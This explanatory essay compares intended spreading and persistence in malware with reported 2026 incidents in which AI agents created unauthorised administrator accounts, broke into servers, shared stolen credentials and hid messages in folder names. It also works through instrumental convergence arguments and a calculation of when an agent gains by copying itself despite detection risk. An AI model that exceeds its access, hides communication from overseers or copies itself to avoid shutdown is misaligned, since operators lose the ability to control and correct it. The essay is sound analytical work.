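# Spreading and Persistence in Malware and in AI Agents: Written on Purpose or Adopted as a Means to a Goal

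## What spreads, what stays, and what it means for either to be intended

Malware is software that someone builds to do harm on other people's computers. A worm is malware that copies itself from one machine to the next over a network, and many worms also take steps to survive a restart or a clean-up. A programmer wrote the code for both the copying and the survival. In 2026, AI companies and outside investigators described similar behaviour in AI agents, which are language models that receive a goal and tools and choose their own steps. The agents had opened accounts, collected credentials and kept access to systems, although nobody had told them to. The everyday words for this behaviour ("persistent", "intended", "autonomous") each have several meanings, which causes much of the confusion about it.

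### Two accounts on two servers

On 18 September 2001, the Nimda worm was spreading across the internet. In *Worm probes*, a message to a mailing list for network operators, Grout (2001) described a file from an infected machine. Among other things, the code added the guest account to the Administrators group and enabled it. Grout claimed to have only "non-programming eyes", but later analysis of the worm describes the same routine.

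On 26 June 2026 OpenAI was running AI agents through ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working break-in. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents found a flaw in Artifactory, the internal server that supplied them with software packages, and obtained administrator credentials. Another agent then used those credentials to create a lasting local user account, which nobody had asked it to do. Many of the test's tasks may be impossible (no model has solved 198 of the 898), and agents that got stuck tended to probe their surroundings for another way through. This agent likely created the account because its task was blocked, but that is an inference, since OpenAI does not give the agent's reasoning.

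MITRE ATT&CK's *Create Account* (2020), an entry in a public catalogue of intruders' techniques, covers accounts made by very different culprits. Flame, a piece of malware, can create accounts named HelpAssistant. The hacking group APT3 created one called support_388945a0. In a more recent campaign, human attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to make a backdoor account. Someone who found any of these accounts would see much the same thing, a login that nobody in the organisation had approved. They could not tell from the login alone whether a program, a person or an agent had made it, or on whose orders.

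### Spreading, staying and doing the job

Propagation is the process by which software, or something it carries, gets from one machine or account to another. The Nimda worm mailed copies of itself to addresses it found, copied itself into open shared folders and scanned for vulnerable web servers. CERT/CC's *CERT Advisory CA-2001-26 Nimda Worm* (2001) warned on the first day of the outbreak that it seemed to spread by several routes. The US government definition in the IADC Lexicon's *Worm* assumes that the program itself travels, but with agents it need not. In July 2026, one OpenAI agent spread access without any copy of the model having to move, by posting 14 sets of Hugging Face user credentials to an improvised message board on Artifactory, where agents in later test runs could pick them up.

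Persistence means keeping access or presence on a system after an event that should have ended it. The examples in MITRE ATT&CK include restarts and changed credentials, and for agents the end of a session also counts. For instance, a program can add itself to the items Windows starts at login, so that it runs again after the computer is restarted and the user logs in.

The payload is the part of malware that does what the attacker wants, apart from spreading and staying. Ransomware's payload, for example, encrypts the victim's files. The same spreading code can carry different payloads. IEEE's *Computer worms* describes hybrids that combine a worm's propagation with ransomware, spyware or tools for flooding a website with traffic.

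Hildegard had all of these functions. Unit 42 (2021), a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found this malware attacking clusters of cloud machines. The malware looked for poorly secured machines on the internal network and tried to spread to as many containers (the sealed units in which cloud software runs) as it could. Its payload mined cryptocurrency. One of its scripts created a user called "monerodaemon", and MITRE ATT&CK classifies this as persistence. But the script also installed the ordinary software for the currency Monero and started it as a service, so the account may have existed simply to run that service. Even when malware has a human author, it can be hard to tell which function a new account serves. Hildegard was not a pure worm, because a human attacker was also working through a remote connection.

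### Three things that people call persistence

OpenAI's report also uses "persistence" for a behavioural trait. OpenAI trained the internal research model behind most of the July activity to be "highly persistent and diligent in its work", meaning that it rarely gave up. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) adopted OpenAI's label, "highly-persistent", in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, an outside review by the AI evaluation organisation METR with a researcher from Redwood Research. "Tenacity" is a clearer name for this trait, and it leaves "persistence" free to mean access that lasts. Tenacity mattered in the incident, where the 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

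Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) mixed the two meanings of persistence when it called the agents persistent for setting up a new message board after OpenAI had shut down the first. OpenAI took the compromised server offline on 5 July and revoked the agents' credentials. On 8 July, agents built another board on Artifactory, hiding messages in folder names. The first board had not survived the clean-up; agents had looked again and found a new way. The difference matters for clean-up because a channel that survives points to a leftover foothold that someone has to find, while a channel that agents rebuild means that the route is still open and the agents still have a reason to use it. A habit from training could also have outlasted the server, since OpenAI notes that the model behind the second board had been in training while the first one existed.

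Some people take "persistence" to imply that the agent wants to go on existing, but neither lasting access nor tenacity shows this. The Nimda worm kept its access without wanting anything. The account created on 26 June did not prolong the run of the agent that made it, because a login on a package server does not keep a model running. Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined experiments to gather information for the group, at the risk of failing their own task. This is weak evidence about survival, because failing a task is not the same as being shut down, and some of these agents already expected disqualification and had little to lose. It is better evidence that an agent can be extremely tenacious without protecting its own prospects.

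### What an agent consists of

Live Science's *'Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it'* describes an agent's basic loop, in which the model receives a goal and tools, takes a step, observes the result and uses it to choose the next step. Several separable parts make that loop run, and whether an agent can spread or stay depends on which part is meant.

| Part | What it is | Can someone copy it? | After the run ends |
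|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that make up the trained model | Yes, as files; whoever has them can run a copy on suitable hardware | They remain in storage |
| Instructions | The operator's standing text (the system prompt) and the task | Yes, as text | They remain wherever someone saved them |
| Tools | A command line, a browser, a package installer, and any passwords or tokens that go with them | Yes; passwords and tokens are especially easy to pass on | Passwords and tokens work until they expire or someone revokes them |
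| Harness | The surrounding program, which feeds text to the model and carries out its tool calls | Yes, as ordinary software | It can start another run |
| Instance | One running copy of the model, with the record of its work so far | The record, if someone saves it | It stops |

An account that an agent creates is separate from the agent, and what an instance leaves behind can matter more than the instance itself. On 19 July agents running a different internal model found signing-key material that earlier agents had left in a cache, and used it to make themselves administrators again, without needing a surviving instance or copied weights. OpenAI's responders therefore removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created, as well as shutting down the running workloads and locking away the weights. On 29 July they were still shutting down another version of the model that they had missed.

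A model's behaviour depends on its harness and system prompt as well as its weights. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the harness and system prompt of a commercial product. OpenAI measured this itself, on a test it built after the incident. If the result holds up, a stolen copy of the weights could behave quite differently from the public product, because the thief would choose the instructions.

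### Goals, and steps towards them

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental subgoal because it helps to reach another goal. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* describes an Australian man who asked his AI assistant to move him up the waitlist for a fitness class. The assistant discovered that the booking system let one user cancel another's reservation, and it cancelled a stranger's. As far as anyone can tell, the cancellation was only a subgoal that served the goal of moving the man up the list.

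One way to tell whether a behaviour was written on purpose or adopted as a means to a goal is to ask whether it would still happen without the obstacle. If a place had come free, an assistant that cared only about the waitlist would have had no reason to cancel anything. Similarly, on 8 May an OpenAI agent had to complete a spreadsheet from documents on Google Drive but had no internet access, so it tried to break into Artifactory to get it. If it had already had the documents, it would presumably have left the server alone. Nimda's account routine, by contrast, was in its code and did not depend on a blocked task.

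Training makes the test less reliable. OpenAI found cases in which a model received a reward after probing out-of-bounds parts of its environment, and found that such probing became more common over one of the training runs. A model with that history might keep probing when it no longer helps. That would be a reinforced habit, but from outside it can look just like a subgoal. The final goal is also uncertain. The model may have been pursuing a finished spreadsheet or a good score, and either goal would have led it to look for the documents. Some subgoals, such as keeping access, would help with so many different goals that theorists expect them to recur, a thesis known as instrumental convergence.

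### What "who intended this?" leaves open

Official definitions of malware tend to include intention. NIST, the US standards institute, lists one that covers software "intentionally included or inserted in a system for a harmful purpose". Intention is easy to identify in Nimda, because whoever wrote the account routine also put it there to serve the worm. Asking who intended an AI agent's behaviour involves separate questions about who wrote it, what it was for, and who could have foreseen it.

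A behaviour is authored when a person deliberately puts it into a system, as code or as an explicit instruction. Nimda's account was authored. The backdoor account in the Claude Code campaign most likely was too, since attackers used the agent to get what they wanted, even if the agent composed the actual commands. According to OpenAI, nobody authored the account of 26 June. People had written the test, trained the model and given many workloads the same password, which helped make the account possible, but none of this was an instruction to create it.

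Purpose can exist without an author. The agent's account was probably for getting further with a test, even though no person had that purpose in mind. Purpose is also harder to determine than authorship. OpenAI says that its agents were trying to cheat by finding the solutions online. Wijk and colleagues, who read the messages and reasoning of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, and less to find answer keys. In both explanations the break-in was a means to passing the test, but they differ on what the agents hoped to find.

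What people could have foreseen depends on when they saw the warning signs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported an alert on 27 June, which responders traced to agents using the message board to move through the network. On-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop. The alert came a day too late to warn anyone about the account of 26 June, but it is highly relevant to what happened afterwards. Observations from a month earlier are more relevant to the account itself. By about 26 May, an internal OpenAI team had already seen an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. People can fail to foresee something they should have foreseen without having wanted it, so the fact that nobody wrote the behaviour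 on purpose does not settle the question of blame.

One practical problem is establishing why an agent misbehaved. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants inquiries to ask which "motives" drove the misbehaviour and how training and deployment produced them. Investigators cannot answer that from a list of accounts and stolen passwords. They need the agent's transcript, which records what it did and, if the company kept it, its written reasoning. They also need grounds for trusting that reasoning.

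On 18 June an OpenAI agent that was supposed to be researching public healthcare spending broke into an Australian government statistics service. Criminal liability often depends on knowledge and intent, and, as Live Science points out, an AI system is not a legal person. Joanna Smykowski, a New York lawyer interviewed by Live Science, doubts that a company can escape responsibility by saying that its AI acted on its own. It is still unsettled which people are responsible, and whether they are responsible for wanting the result or for failing to prevent it.

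The last problem is how to classify the account the agent created on 26 June. A component taxonomy sorts malware by functional parts such as propagation, persistence and payload, and MITRE ATT&CK's entry on local accounts describes them as a way for an adversary to maintain access. The account did provide lasting access, but if the agent made it only to get through a test, that access may have been a side effect. It is then unclear whether "persistence" refers to what the account did or to what someone wanted from it.

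## How spreading and persistence get into malware

The purpose of a feature should be easier to determine in ordinary malware, because investigators can read the code. The Morris worm of 1988 is a good test case. Eugene Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University, analyzed it routine by routine within weeks of the outbreak. He found that someone had clearly built it to spread, but that its most disruptive effect was probably a mistake.

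### The Morris worm, part by part

The worm began spreading on the evening of 2 November 1988 and reached thousands of computers. It could run only on Sun 3 workstations and on VAX machines with a Berkeley version of Unix. *The Internet Worm Program* (Spafford, 1988) is based on three reconstructions of the code, which agreed on all but minor details. The worm's main parts were separate routines, and each reflects a decision by whoever wrote it.

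| Part | Routines | What they did | The author's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding targets | `if_init`, `rt_init`, `crack_0` | Listed network connections, gateways and trusted machines | To use the victim's own records as well as guessed addresses |
| Getting in | `try_rsh`, `try_fingerd`, `try_sendmail` | Tried a trusted login, then two software flaws | To have several ways in and stop at the first that worked |
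| Copying | `sendWorm`, `waithit` | Sent a small starter program, then the worm itself | To carry versions for both kinds of machine |
| Checking for a copy | `checkother`, `other_sleep` | Looked for another worm on the machine and marked one of the two to quit | To limit the number of copies, with exceptions |
| Hiding | `main`, `xorbuf` | Disguised the running program and scrambled its files in memory | To make the worm hard to find and analyse |

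The worm found targets by reading the machine's network tables and the files in which users list computers they trust or forward mail to. The first way in was a remote login that relied on this trust. The second was an overlong request to `finger`, a service that provides information about users. The excess text overwrote part of the computer's memory with instructions that opened a command line. The third was a debugging option in the mail program `sendmail`, which accepted commands in place of a recipient's address. Once in, the worm sent the starter program, which the target compiled and ran. The starter then connected back to fetch the rest. The worm also guessed passwords, partly from a built-in list of 432 words, and tried them on other machines where the same people had accounts.

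The Morris worm's author wrote its code for spreading and persistence on purpose. Spafford concluded that the author wanted to infect as many machines as possible and to make the worm difficult to track and stop. He found no code that destroyed files, and the worm sent out only copies of itself, so at least the version that got out had no payload.

The worm also had little persistence. It deleted its files from the disk once they were in memory, and Spafford lists no routine that would start it again after a reboot. A restarted machine was presumably clean until another copy got in. Reinfection could happen quickly, because a copy that had run for 12 hours cleared its record of the machines it had infected and might then attack them again.

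Most noticeably, infected machines slowed down and sometimes stopped working because too many copies were running at once. The check for existing copies should have prevented this. When two worms were on the same machine, they exchanged random numbers, and the sum decided which of them would quit. But one worm in seven skipped the check and never took part in a later one. Spafford calls these worms "immortal", and he thinks the author added the rule in case defenders set up a fake worm to make the real ones quit. The rule did not limit the number of copies. A machine that the worm entered 70 times would have about ten immortal copies on average, and any error during the check made more. A worm selected to quit also kept running until it was partway through its password guessing.

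Some of the trouble came from bugs. In one password routine a loop counter never increased, so the regular check for other worms never ran there. Spafford also blames the main loop for forcing each worm to keep infecting machines on its local network. However, in his notes on the routine that does this, he writes that a bug made it give up on local machines immediately, so the one-in-seven rule is the safer explanation.

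Spafford thought the worm's author did not intend the overload, because someone who did not care would hardly have included ways to limit growth. He attributed it to a lack of understanding. Spafford inferred this from the code, since Robert T. Morris, later convicted over the worm, had not publicly confessed when Spafford wrote. The inference is fairly convincing, though the author evidently accepted some duplication. Worms on the same machine tried their targets in different random orders, which made several copies more useful than one. The author seems to have wanted a few extra copies and misjudged how many he would get.

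### Spreading without harm

ANIMAL, an earlier program, was also written to copy itself, but its author, John Walker, took care that it did no damage. It was a guessing game for Univac mainframes, and so many people asked for it that Walker got tired of mailing out magnetic tapes. In January 1975 he wrote PERVADE, a routine that any program could call to spread itself. Walker explains in *The Animal Episode* that while someone played the game, PERVADE looked through every directory the player had access to. If a directory had no copy of ANIMAL, or an older one, PERVADE put in the current version, and it avoided overwriting any unrelated program with the same name. Once a user with special privileges played the game, it copied itself into the system library, where everyone could run it.

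About a week after Walker released ANIMAL in San Francisco, it was well established on a company machine near Washington, D.C. People carried it to other sites on the tapes they exchanged. Walker wanted it to spread, but presumably did not want all of its effects. On some machines, entering a directory's name ran the program most recently added to that directory, so engineers who expected a thermal design program got ANIMAL instead, which told them to think of an animal.

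The spread also stopped by accident. In 1976 Univac released an operating system that stored its file tables in a new format, which it had designed before PERVADE existed. PERVADE's safety checks could not interpret the new tables and rejected every directory, so ANIMAL still worked as a game but no longer copied itself. Some of Walker's colleagues had earlier suggested a second program to find and remove the copies. Walker pointed out that it would probably miss some on archive tapes, and that a single one could restart the spread.

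This is Walker's own account, written ten years after the events, though he says dozens of people could confirm it. If he is right, deliberate spreading code is poor evidence of harmful intent. But Walker wanted people to think about what a malicious program could have done the same way. He had kept the copying separate from the game, so another programmer could have attached PERVADE to something destructive.

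### Combinations that nobody wrote

The Morris worm and ANIMAL had surprising effects, but their code did not change after release. In the 1990s, viruses began to change in the wild. A virus, unlike a worm, attaches itself to other programs or documents and runs when someone opens them. Macro viruses consist of macros, small programs that Microsoft Word stores inside documents, and they proved surprisingly tolerant of damage. In *Mushy Mutating Macros*, the anti-virus researcher Dave Chess counted over 70 variants of a virus called NPAD and attributed virtually all of them to simple corruption. Roughly half of NPAD's 100 lines were payload that rarely ran, so errors there did not stop it from copying itself. In a virus written in machine code, a random change usually breaks the virus.

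Vesselin Bontchev's *Macro Virus Identification Problems* gives further reasons for this tolerance. Many macro viruses made Word ignore errors and carry on with the next line. Virus writers also tended to paste the copying code into several macros, so if one macro broke, another could still spread the virus. Bontchev attributes this more to laziness than to foresight. A writer in the trade magazine Virus Bulletin remarked in April 1998 that Word itself had probably created half a dozen variants of the virus Wazzu in the previous 24 hours. Word 97 also had a built-in converter that translated old macro viruses into its new macro language. Bontchev explains in *The "Pros" and "Cons" of WordBasic Virus Upconversion* that this put anti-virus companies in an awkward position, because they had to create the converted viruses before they could detect them.

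Anti-virus software could also produce a new virus while cleaning up an old one. DZT consisted of two macros, each able to spread without the other. If it infected a copy of Word that already had the virus Concept, one of DZT's macros overwrote a Concept macro with the same name. A clean-up program that could detect only Concept would then delete Concept's macros by name, including the one DZT had replaced. The other DZT macro went on spreading as a new variant. The virus had persisted through a clean-up, although its author had written no code for that purpose.

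Virus authors did not always want such mixing. CAP, written by a 14-year-old boy in Venezuela, deleted all the macros in a document before infecting it, so that it would not pick up foreign code. Because of a quirk in how Word copied macro descriptions, CAP could still pick up macros from other viruses or from ordinary software. Cebu's author took no precautions, and his virus copied every macro it found. One of Bontchev's customers tried to remove Cebu with ScanProt, a Microsoft anti-virus tool that itself consisted of macros, and the virus copied ScanProt throughout his documents. Microsoft had not written ScanProt to spread like that. It spread through Cebu's copying loop, whose author had not chosen which macros it would carry.

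Two complete pieces of malware can also combine. *Virus infects worm by mistake* (Botezatu, 2012) reports that the security company Bitdefender found 40,000 worms with a virus attached among 10 million samples. One pair was the worm Rimecud and the virus Virtob. Rimecud spreads through file-sharing programs, USB drives and chat messages. Virtob adds its code to program files, and since a worm is a program file, it can infect Rimecud too. Every later copy of the infected worm then carries the virus. Virtob also places code inside the Windows login process, which a user cannot stop without crashing the computer. Virtob's author wrote that code on purpose, but probably never planned for Rimecud to spread the virus.

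The size of the problem is harder to judge. Bitdefender's *Viruses, Worms Escape Control to Breed Unpredictable New Computer Threat* (2012) extrapolated to about 260,000 combinations worldwide by assuming that they made up the same share of all 65 million or so known samples as of the samples it examined. This is a count of files, not of infected computers. Botezatu says only that the combinations are "most likely" spontaneous. *Bitdefender researchers find evidence of viruses infecting worms* (2012) pointed out that Bitdefender gave no evidence that a combination does more damage than its two parts would separately. It is quite plausible, though, that a virus spreads further by infecting a worm than it would alone.

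### Whether malware could evolve

If accidents produce working variants, and anti-virus software removes some but not others, malware might evolve. Tierra, a simulation by the biologist Tom Ray, shows how far such evolution can go in favourable conditions. Ray wrote a self-copying program of 80 instructions and let its descendants compete inside a simulated computer that sometimes made copying errors. According to the University of Delaware Messenger, the smallest descendant had only 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast. Some descendants became parasites that had lost their own copying code and used a neighbour's. Ray said that he "had no idea" this would happen. But he had written the ability to copy into the first program himself. James Madison University's *Tierra*, adapted from Ray's own text, says that the approach starts with hand-crafted organisms that can already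 replicate.

Ray suggested in *An Approach to the Synthesis* that evolving machine code should be able to generate any level of complexity, but he had deliberately made Tierra's language more forgiving of mutations than ordinary machine code. In *Darwin Inside the Machines*, Iliopoulos, Ször and Adami (2011) tried to find a way round this problem, with an argument that dates from 2008. Evolution needs copying, variation, and differences in how well the variants reproduce. Malware already copies itself, and anti-virus scanners put it under constant selective pressure, as *Taking the redpill* (2011) also notes, but it lacks useful variation. Many viruses rewrite their code so that each copy looks different, but every copy still behaves the same way, so a scanner that recognises the behaviour can catch them all.

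Random changes could in principle produce new behaviour, but nearly all of them are fatal. Iliopoulos and colleagues say that ideally 10 to 40 percent of mutations should be neutral, meaning that the program still works as well as before. Code for ordinary x86 processors tolerates changes to only a fraction of a percent. They therefore propose that malware could borrow functions that already work. They describe a piece of malware as a set of functions:

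M = {M₁, M₂, …, M_N}

A programmer adds an "evolutionary function", EF, which has some chance in each generation of taking code from the surrounding system and adding it to the set. The result is:

M(EF) = {M₁, M₂, …, M_N, EF, N₁, …, N_m}

Here N₁ to N_m are the borrowed functions. Most would be useless, but one might happen to make the malware look like ordinary software or open a new route to other machines. Copies with that function would leave more descendants.

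In a long-running experiment, *E. coli* took about 31,500 generations to evolve the ability to feed on citrate. Iliopoulos and colleagues estimate that malware could go through that many in weeks, so time is not much of an obstacle in this argument. The borrowing step is weaker. They claim that a borrowed function is much more likely to be neutral than a random change, but they do not measure how often it is, and code that works in one program can easily break another. They also accept that evolution might mostly produce harmless forms.

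Iliopoulos and colleagues knew of no self-evolving malware, only failed attempts. The cases they cited were accidents, such as a corrupted copy of the virus CIH that most scanners missed, and Pinfi, a virus that had travelled on worms years before Bitdefender's count. Chess took the possibility of evolution seriously but still expected the most significant new viruses to be written on purpose. If someone did build self-evolving malware, that person would have to write the evolutionary function and the first copying routine. A new way of spreading that evolved later would be a real exception, because no one would have written it.

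### Spreading code by someone else

The person who releases malware may not have written the part that spreads. Even the Morris worm probably contained borrowed code. Spafford concluded that someone else had written its password-checking routine, because it ran nine times faster than the standard Berkeley version, was much better than the rest of the program, and could decrypt as well as encrypt, although the worm never needed to decrypt. He also questioned whether the worm's author had invented the `finger` attack, which worked only on VAX machines although the worm ran on Suns too. Three graduate students at Purdue made a Sun version in under three hours. If the worm's author could not do the same, he may not have invented the original attack.

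Builder kits completely separate writing the spreading code from deciding to release it. A kit is a program that generates malware from the user's menu choices, so the user barely needs to know how to program. In February 2001 Jan de Wit, a young Dutchman, released the Anna Kournikova e-mail worm, which he had made with a kit called VBS Worm Generator. The kit's author had written the spreading routine, but it was de Wit who chose to release the worm. Both acts were deliberate, so the spreading still counts as written on purpose.

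Some features of malware are therefore unintended. People almost always write the ability to spread on purpose, because copying takes a good deal of working code, and accidents are far more likely to alter such code than to produce it. But often nobody chose how far the malware spreads, how much load it causes or what it picks up on the way. Malware may survive a clean-up because it has special code for doing so, as in Virtob, or only because whoever does the cleaning makes a mistake.

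## Why staying and spreading can serve almost any goal

An AI agent can write its own copying code, or find ordinary commands that do the same job, whereas a worm relies on code that a programmer wrote in advance. The usual explanation for why an agent with some other task would copy itself is instrumental convergence, the thesis that many different final goals favour the same subgoals. This thesis explains fairly well why an agent might try to keep running, but less well why it might copy itself.

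### The argument step by step

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro predicted that without special precautions a chess-playing robot would resist attempts to turn it off, break into other machines, copy itself and take resources, although nobody had programmed it to do so. He called such tendencies "drives", meaning only that they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized the idea. He listed self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources as things that would help with a wide range of final goals, and concluded that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them.

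For staying in operation, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The agent has a final goal and chooses the actions that it expects to serve that goal best.
2. The agent has not yet achieved the goal, and doing so will take more work.
3. The work is more likely to get done if the agent keeps running and keeps the same goal.
4. The agent can do something to keep itself running, and understands that it can.
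5. Doing so costs the goal less than it gains, and nothing else the agent values outweighs the benefit.
6. So the agent will act to keep itself running.
7. Premises 2 to 5 hold for a wide range of final goals and situations.
8. So agents with very different final goals will act to keep themselves running.

The same steps work for resources or access if "keeps running" becomes "has more computing power" or "has a working password".

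Most of the disagreement is about premise 5, on downsides, and premise 7, on how many goals qualify. Bostrom infers what an agent will probably pursue from what would help it, without mentioning downsides. A chess robot has a reason to stay switched on during a game, but it can probably win without breaking into other people's machines. In *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, Chin (2026) argues more cautiously that a capable system may have a reason to stay active if this helps with its goal.

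What it means to "serve" a goal is also less obvious than it looks. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom's case needs an account of this, and doubts that the existing accounts support his more dangerous conclusions. The calculations below use the simplest account, in which an action serves a goal if it makes success more likely.

### Counting the goals that favour shutdown

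In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to prove a version of the claim that most goals favour staying in operation. They used Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model of choice over time. Each has a finite set of states, a set of actions, and probabilities for where each action leads. A reward function assigns a number to each state. A policy specifies what the agent does in every state, and an optimal policy yields as much reward as possible. Turner and colleagues kept the environment fixed and varied the rewards to see how many reward functions made a given action optimal.

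A toy example illustrates the main idea. Suppose an agent can reach four end states equally easily: shutdown, A, B and C. It stays forever in whichever it chooses, and only the reward there matters. If each state's reward is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, such as a random number between 0 and 1, each state is equally likely to have the highest reward. Shutdown is therefore best in one case out of four, and an optimal agent avoids it in the other three. With *n* end states, shutdown would be best in one case out of *n*. The agent needs no survival instinct to avoid shutdown, because shutdown is only one of several options.

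The theorem does not require random rewards. Turner and colleagues take any reward function and consider every way of shuffling its values among the states. With four states and four different rewards, there are 24 arrangements, and shutdown gets the highest reward in only 6 of them. In general, if an agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, then for any one state it could stay in forever, at least as many arrangements favour ending up elsewhere as favour that state. In their larger example, Pac-Man, the game stays on a single final screen if a ghost catches the player, while a surviving player can still reach thousands of long-run outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favour survival, including ones unrelated to the game's score.

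Turner and colleagues also define power, as the average reward that an agent could obtain from a state if it did not yet know which reward function it would have:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

In this formula only, s is a state. V\* is the most reward an agent can collect starting from s, and R(s) is the reward of s, which the agent can no longer affect. The discount rate γ sets how much later rewards count, and E means the average over reward functions. The fraction in front keeps the result finite. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2. A state from which the agent can settle either in shutdown or in one other state has a power of 2/3, because the higher of two random draws averages 2/3. Power in this sense measures useful options, which an agent could use for something harmless.

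The theorem covers only where optimal agents end up in the long run, not which route they take. Turner and colleagues suggest that such agents would gather resources at the expense of others, but they call this a conjecture. The toy case has only one agent, so it doesn't cover copies.

### From staying in operation to making copies

A reason to stay in operation gives an agent a reason to copy itself only if at least three other conditions hold: the copy shares the agent's goal, copying is possible and takes few resources, and copying does not provoke a response that ends the task.

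Copying an agent's weights is not enough to give the copy the same goal. A language-model agent's current goal is largely in its instructions, so a copy that starts without them would have no information about the task. A different harness or system prompt could also change what the copy does. Even a copy that starts with the right goal would have to keep it. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author, argues that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. If so, rationality alone would not keep the copy on the task.

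If the copy does share the goal, the goal depends less on the original, so the original can have less reason to protect itself. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* describes two AIs with the same goal, where the less capable one might destroy itself to leave the more capable one in control. In 2026, some of OpenAI's agents took risks with their own runs to gather information for the others.

An agent's access determines whether it can copy itself and how easily. To copy its weights to another company's machines, an agent must read very large files, move them, and find suitable hardware to run them. Starting a second instance through a service it already uses could take a single command. Passing on a password is easier still, and it spreads access without creating another instance. The general argument covers all three, but they take very different amounts of effort.

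### When a copy is worth the risk

How much risk a copy is worth can be worked out in a simple example. Suppose an agent finishes its task only if it survives until the end, which has probability *s*. It can make one copy, which has the same task and the same chance of survival, independently of the original. The task then fails only if both are lost, so the chance of finishing rises from *s* to 1 − (1 − *s*)². However, with probability *d* someone detects the copying and shuts everything down. Copying pays if:

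(1 − d) × [1 − (1 − s)²] > s

The expression in square brackets equals s(2 − s). Dividing both sides by s gives (1 − d)(2 − s) > 1, and therefore:

d < (1 − s)/(2 − s)

| Chance of finishing alone (s) | Chance with one undetected copy | Copying pays if the risk of detection (d) is below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 33% |
| 90% | 99% | 9.1% |
| 99% | 99.99% | 1.0% |

At s = 0.9, making a copy raises the agent's chance of finishing from 90% to 94% if the detection risk is 5%, but lowers it to 89% if the risk is 10%. These numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real agent, but they show that an agent already likely to survive has very little reason to risk making a copy.

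The result depends heavily on the assumptions. The copy is valuable because it can keep running when the original is stopped. Two instances on the same server would both stop if an operator switched the server off, and a copy that always stopped when the original did would be worthless. If the copy's survival is tied to the original's half the time, the threshold at s = 0.9 drops from 9.1% to 4.8%. It drops by the same amount if the copy survives independently but has only a 50% chance of working on the original's task and otherwise does nothing.

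The assumption that detection ends both the original and the copy greatly weakens the case for copying. If the person who noticed the copy only deleted it, the original would be no worse off, and a copy that took no resources to make would always be worth trying. Real responses often fall between these two extremes. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff investigated an alert about agents moving through the network and let the test continue.

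This example also treats copying as having no effect on each instance's chance of finishing. In practice, the two instances might have to share time or computing power, which would make each less likely to finish. If each one's chance fell from 90% to 80%, at least one would still finish 96% of the time, but the acceptable risk of detection would drop from 9.1% to about 6%. If each one's chance fell below about 68%, copying would not be worthwhile even with no risk of detection.

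The example also assumes that a surviving agent always succeeds. If each surviving instance solves the task only half the time, independently of the other, the chance of finishing alone falls from 90% to 45%, and copying improves the odds as long as the detection risk is below about 35%. The copy then helps mostly by making another attempt. This may be the better reason for copying on very hard tasks, although two instances of the same model will often get stuck at the same point.

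Further copies help much less. At s = 0.9, once an agent has one undetected copy, a second raises its chance of finishing from 99% to 99.9%, which justifies a detection risk of about 0.9%. An agent that reasoned this way would have little reason to spread widely, whereas a worm keeps copying itself no matter how many copies exist, unless its author limits it. If the goal is open-ended, such as Omohundro's robot winning as many games as possible, further copies remain useful because each one can play more games.

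### Useful to have, but worth pursuing?

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow thinks that the general thesis is mostly false. His central distinction in *Instrumental Divergence* is between what would be useful to have and what is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with many of his goals, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because trying would take time and could fail. Similarly, in the copying example, an undetected copy always improves the agent's chances, but trying to make one often does not.

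Gallow then asks what would follow if we knew nothing about an agent's desires. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and picks her desires at random, subject to three conditions. The expected strength of her desire is the same for every outcome, the actual strength is as likely to exceed that average by a given amount as to fall short of it by the same amount, and how strongly she desires one outcome is independent of how strongly she desires another. Gallow proves that for any two actions in a one-off decision, Sia is as likely to prefer the first as the second. He concludes that we should not consider her more likely than not to choose what promotes her own survival.

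This result is compatible with Turner and colleagues', though the two seem to conflict. In the toy case, shutdown beats state A exactly half the time, but it wins overall only a quarter of the time because it also has to beat B and C. Gallow accepts this kind of effect, and finds that Sia tends to favour actions that allow more choices later. Suppose a game offers her a different prize each day and ends when she takes one. If the list of prizes is long, she will probably wait on the first day, because that day's prize is unlikely to be her favourite. Gallow also finds that she tends to leave less to chance and, in many simple decisions, to keep her present desires.

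But having more choices is different from staying alive. Gallow shows this with a game in which Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Playing leads to more possible choices, so if her desires are random, she will probably play. Turner's result supports self-preservation only where surviving leaves more options, as it does in Pac-Man. This is often true for an AI agent, since it can do nothing after being shut down.

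One could object that real agents do not have random desires. Gallow assumes they do for the sake of argument, because he is examining Bostrom's claim that we can infer nothing about an agent's goals from its intelligence alone. He agrees that it is fair to think an agent trained for a task is more likely to want to perform it. If the task is to repair a program, the agent has a clear reason to avoid being shut down halfway through, however likely a randomly chosen desire would be to give it one.

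### Deriving the pressure from the goal

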